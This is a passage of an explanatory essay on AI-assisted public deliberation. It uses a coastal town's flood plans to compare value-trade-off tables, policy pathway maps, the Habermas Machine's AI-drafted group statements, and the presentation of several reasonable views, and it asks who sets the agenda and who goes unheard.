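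These remedies work better together. The council could approve a monthly plan, forbid the felling of trees it has listed, limit each day's total spending, and have an official check 20 of the remaining decisions. The list and the limit would then reflect the council's values, and the system would decide only what the council had knowingly left to it.

### Two councillors who disagree

Suppose two councillors, Hale and Brandt, accept every forecast for the flood plans and have stated their trade-offs as prices. Hale values protecting a home at 350,000 and puts no value on the wetland. Brandt values protecting one at 150,000 and a hectare of wetland at 1m. The table gives the value of the homes each plan protects, minus its cost and the value of any wetland lost, in millions. It leaves out the small wall (D), which comes last for both, and the number of households that must move.

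| Plan | Hale | Brandt | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall | 235 | 15 | 125 |
| B, restored marsh | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| C, relocation | 230 | 30 | 130 |

Hale would choose the sea wall and Brandt the marsh. A system that averaged their prices would recommend relocation, which both rank second. Relocation might be a reasonable compromise, but it would make 1,000 households move, and neither councillor has set a price on that. If the system reported only the winner, the council wouldn't know that relocation was a compromise, or what the compromise left out.

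The system can find out which part of the disagreement matters by combining one councillor's price for a home with the other's price for wetland:

| | Wetland worth nothing | Wetland worth 1m a hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Home worth 350,000 | Sea wall | Relocation |
| Home worth 150,000 | Sea wall | Marsh |

The sea wall comes first for both councillors, despite their different values for a home, as long as a hectare of wetland is worth less than 125,000. Hale and Brandt can therefore put off their argument about homes and discuss what the wetland is worth, perhaps after visiting it together. If they settle on a figure below 125,000, they agree on the sea wall while still disagreeing about the value of a home. If they settle on 1m, the choice between relocation and the marsh depends on the value of a home.

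The same method works for a larger group. The system can compare the plans separately for each person, using the values that person places on the outcomes. It can then report how many people each plan suits best, and which changes in those values would make a different plan suit them better. It should leave the council to decide whether to vote, bargain or keep talking.

### Mapping the routes

Many public decisions involve a sequence of choices over decades. In a 2015 paper, Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who had helped lead the UN climate panel's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed that experts act as mapmakers. The experts would set out several policy pathways, including the side effects and value judgements of each, and politicians would choose among them. The two thought that people may change their aims once they see what the means would involve,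 so experts can't simply find the best means to a fixed end.

One pathway for the town might be to restore the marsh now and add a wall in 20 years if the sea has risen by more than a set amount. The map should show that this choice means accepting weaker protection for 300 homes in the meantime, in return for keeping the wetland and delaying a large expense. Another might be to build the wall at once, on the assumption that nobody should have to wait for stronger protection.

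AI could make such maps cheaper. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, wants policymakers to use AI to explore several possible futures, because a single prediction can make the future look fixed. But whoever commissions and draws the map sets the agenda. If nobody models a pathway in which the town moves gradually over 50 years, the council is unlikely to debate it. Pérez-Ortiz asks mapmakers to involve marginalised groups and to be fair to future generations, whose wishes they have to guess.

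### Letting a machine draft the agreement

A different practice looks for words that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph answering a question.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
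3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The people rank the few drafts that survive and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement and the people rank the new versions.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that in each round the machine writes 16 drafts for each of the four statements it shows. Predicted votes therefore eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone in the group reads them.

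In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other experiments, groups became less divided after using the machine, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. The machine's margin over the mediators is modest, and they weren't professionals, but it took seconds while they took minutes. That speed could matter a great deal for public consultations. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely praised one, on how to allocate kidneys in the United States, that took 20 years.

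Choosing the rule for counting the predicted votes requires a value judgement. Suppose three residents would score one draft 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would all give another draft 6. The first has the higher average, while the second is better for the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues explain that they tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the machine, and that designers could adjust the rule to give minorities more influence. The published machine represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion at first but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism, and deciding whether that is a fault also requires a value judgement.

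High rankings also don't show what kind of agreement a group has reached. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that people may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have found wording that was acceptable enough to everyone. Participants' own positions did move closer together, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. Still, in the flood case, Hale and Brandt could both sign "The town should protect as many homes as it can while respecting the marsh", which wouldn't rule out any of the four plans. The council can check for this by asking everyone who endorses a statement to write down, separately, which plans it excludes.

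The researchers chose the questions by generating them with a language model, then vetting them to avoid provoking offensive comments. The vetting may have removed some disputes that people most needed to discuss. One remaining question was whether to lower the voting age to 16. All the participants were adults, so the 16- and 17-year-olds who would have gained the vote had no say in the answer.

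*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the machine gives people a secondary role in deliberation. A successor, *Habermolt* (2026), goes further by giving each user an AI representative that can write a candidate statement and ranks everyone else's. The user can edit or withdraw what it has written. This takes very little of the user's time, but a user who stops checking has handed over the ranking, much as tired programmers hand over their approvals.

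*Habermolt* contrasts this with Pol.is, an older platform that shows where people disagree. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people with similar votes. A town that used Pol.is would still have to choose, but its residents would have written the statements themselves.

### Presenting several views

A system can also answer a contested question by giving several reasonable views with the case for each. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named this approach "Overton pluralism" in 2024, after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will accept. If a resident asks whether the town should relocate, the answer might explain why some people would put safety first, why others would refuse to break up a neighbourhood, and why others would rather wait.

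This is the quickest of the three practices, and it avoids choosing between the views. The user chooses the question, but the developer or the model's training determines which views count as reasonable. Leaving out "let the harbour go and compensate nobody" might be right, but it is a value judgement. Three paragraphs of equal length also don't show how many people hold each view. The model composes the tenant's view from text that other people wrote, without consulting anyone in the town, so it may miss what matters to the tenants of this lane.

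| Practice | What people receive | Who sets the agenda | Who may be affected but not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pathways | Several routes, with the values behind each | Whoever commissions and draws the map | People the mapmakers don't consult, and future residents |
| AI-drafted group statements | One text that the group can endorse | Whoever writes the question and picks the voting rule | Everyone outside the group |
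| Several reasonable views | A range of positions, with no winner | The user, within limits the developer sets | Everyone except the user |

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that people should ask for whom a system is aligned, because it can serve one group well at another's expense. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected are the least able to correct the system. LaCroix treats this as a problem of governance that better engineering alone can't solve.

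The town's system can use the forecasts to list everyone a plan would affect, and the clerk can mark the groups the council has heard from. The list might include the 35 households on the lane that the marsh would flood, and the next village along the coast, where a sea wall could make erosion worse. The council can then invite both to speak before it sets its prices. The people of both places should decide how much say the village has over the town's wall.
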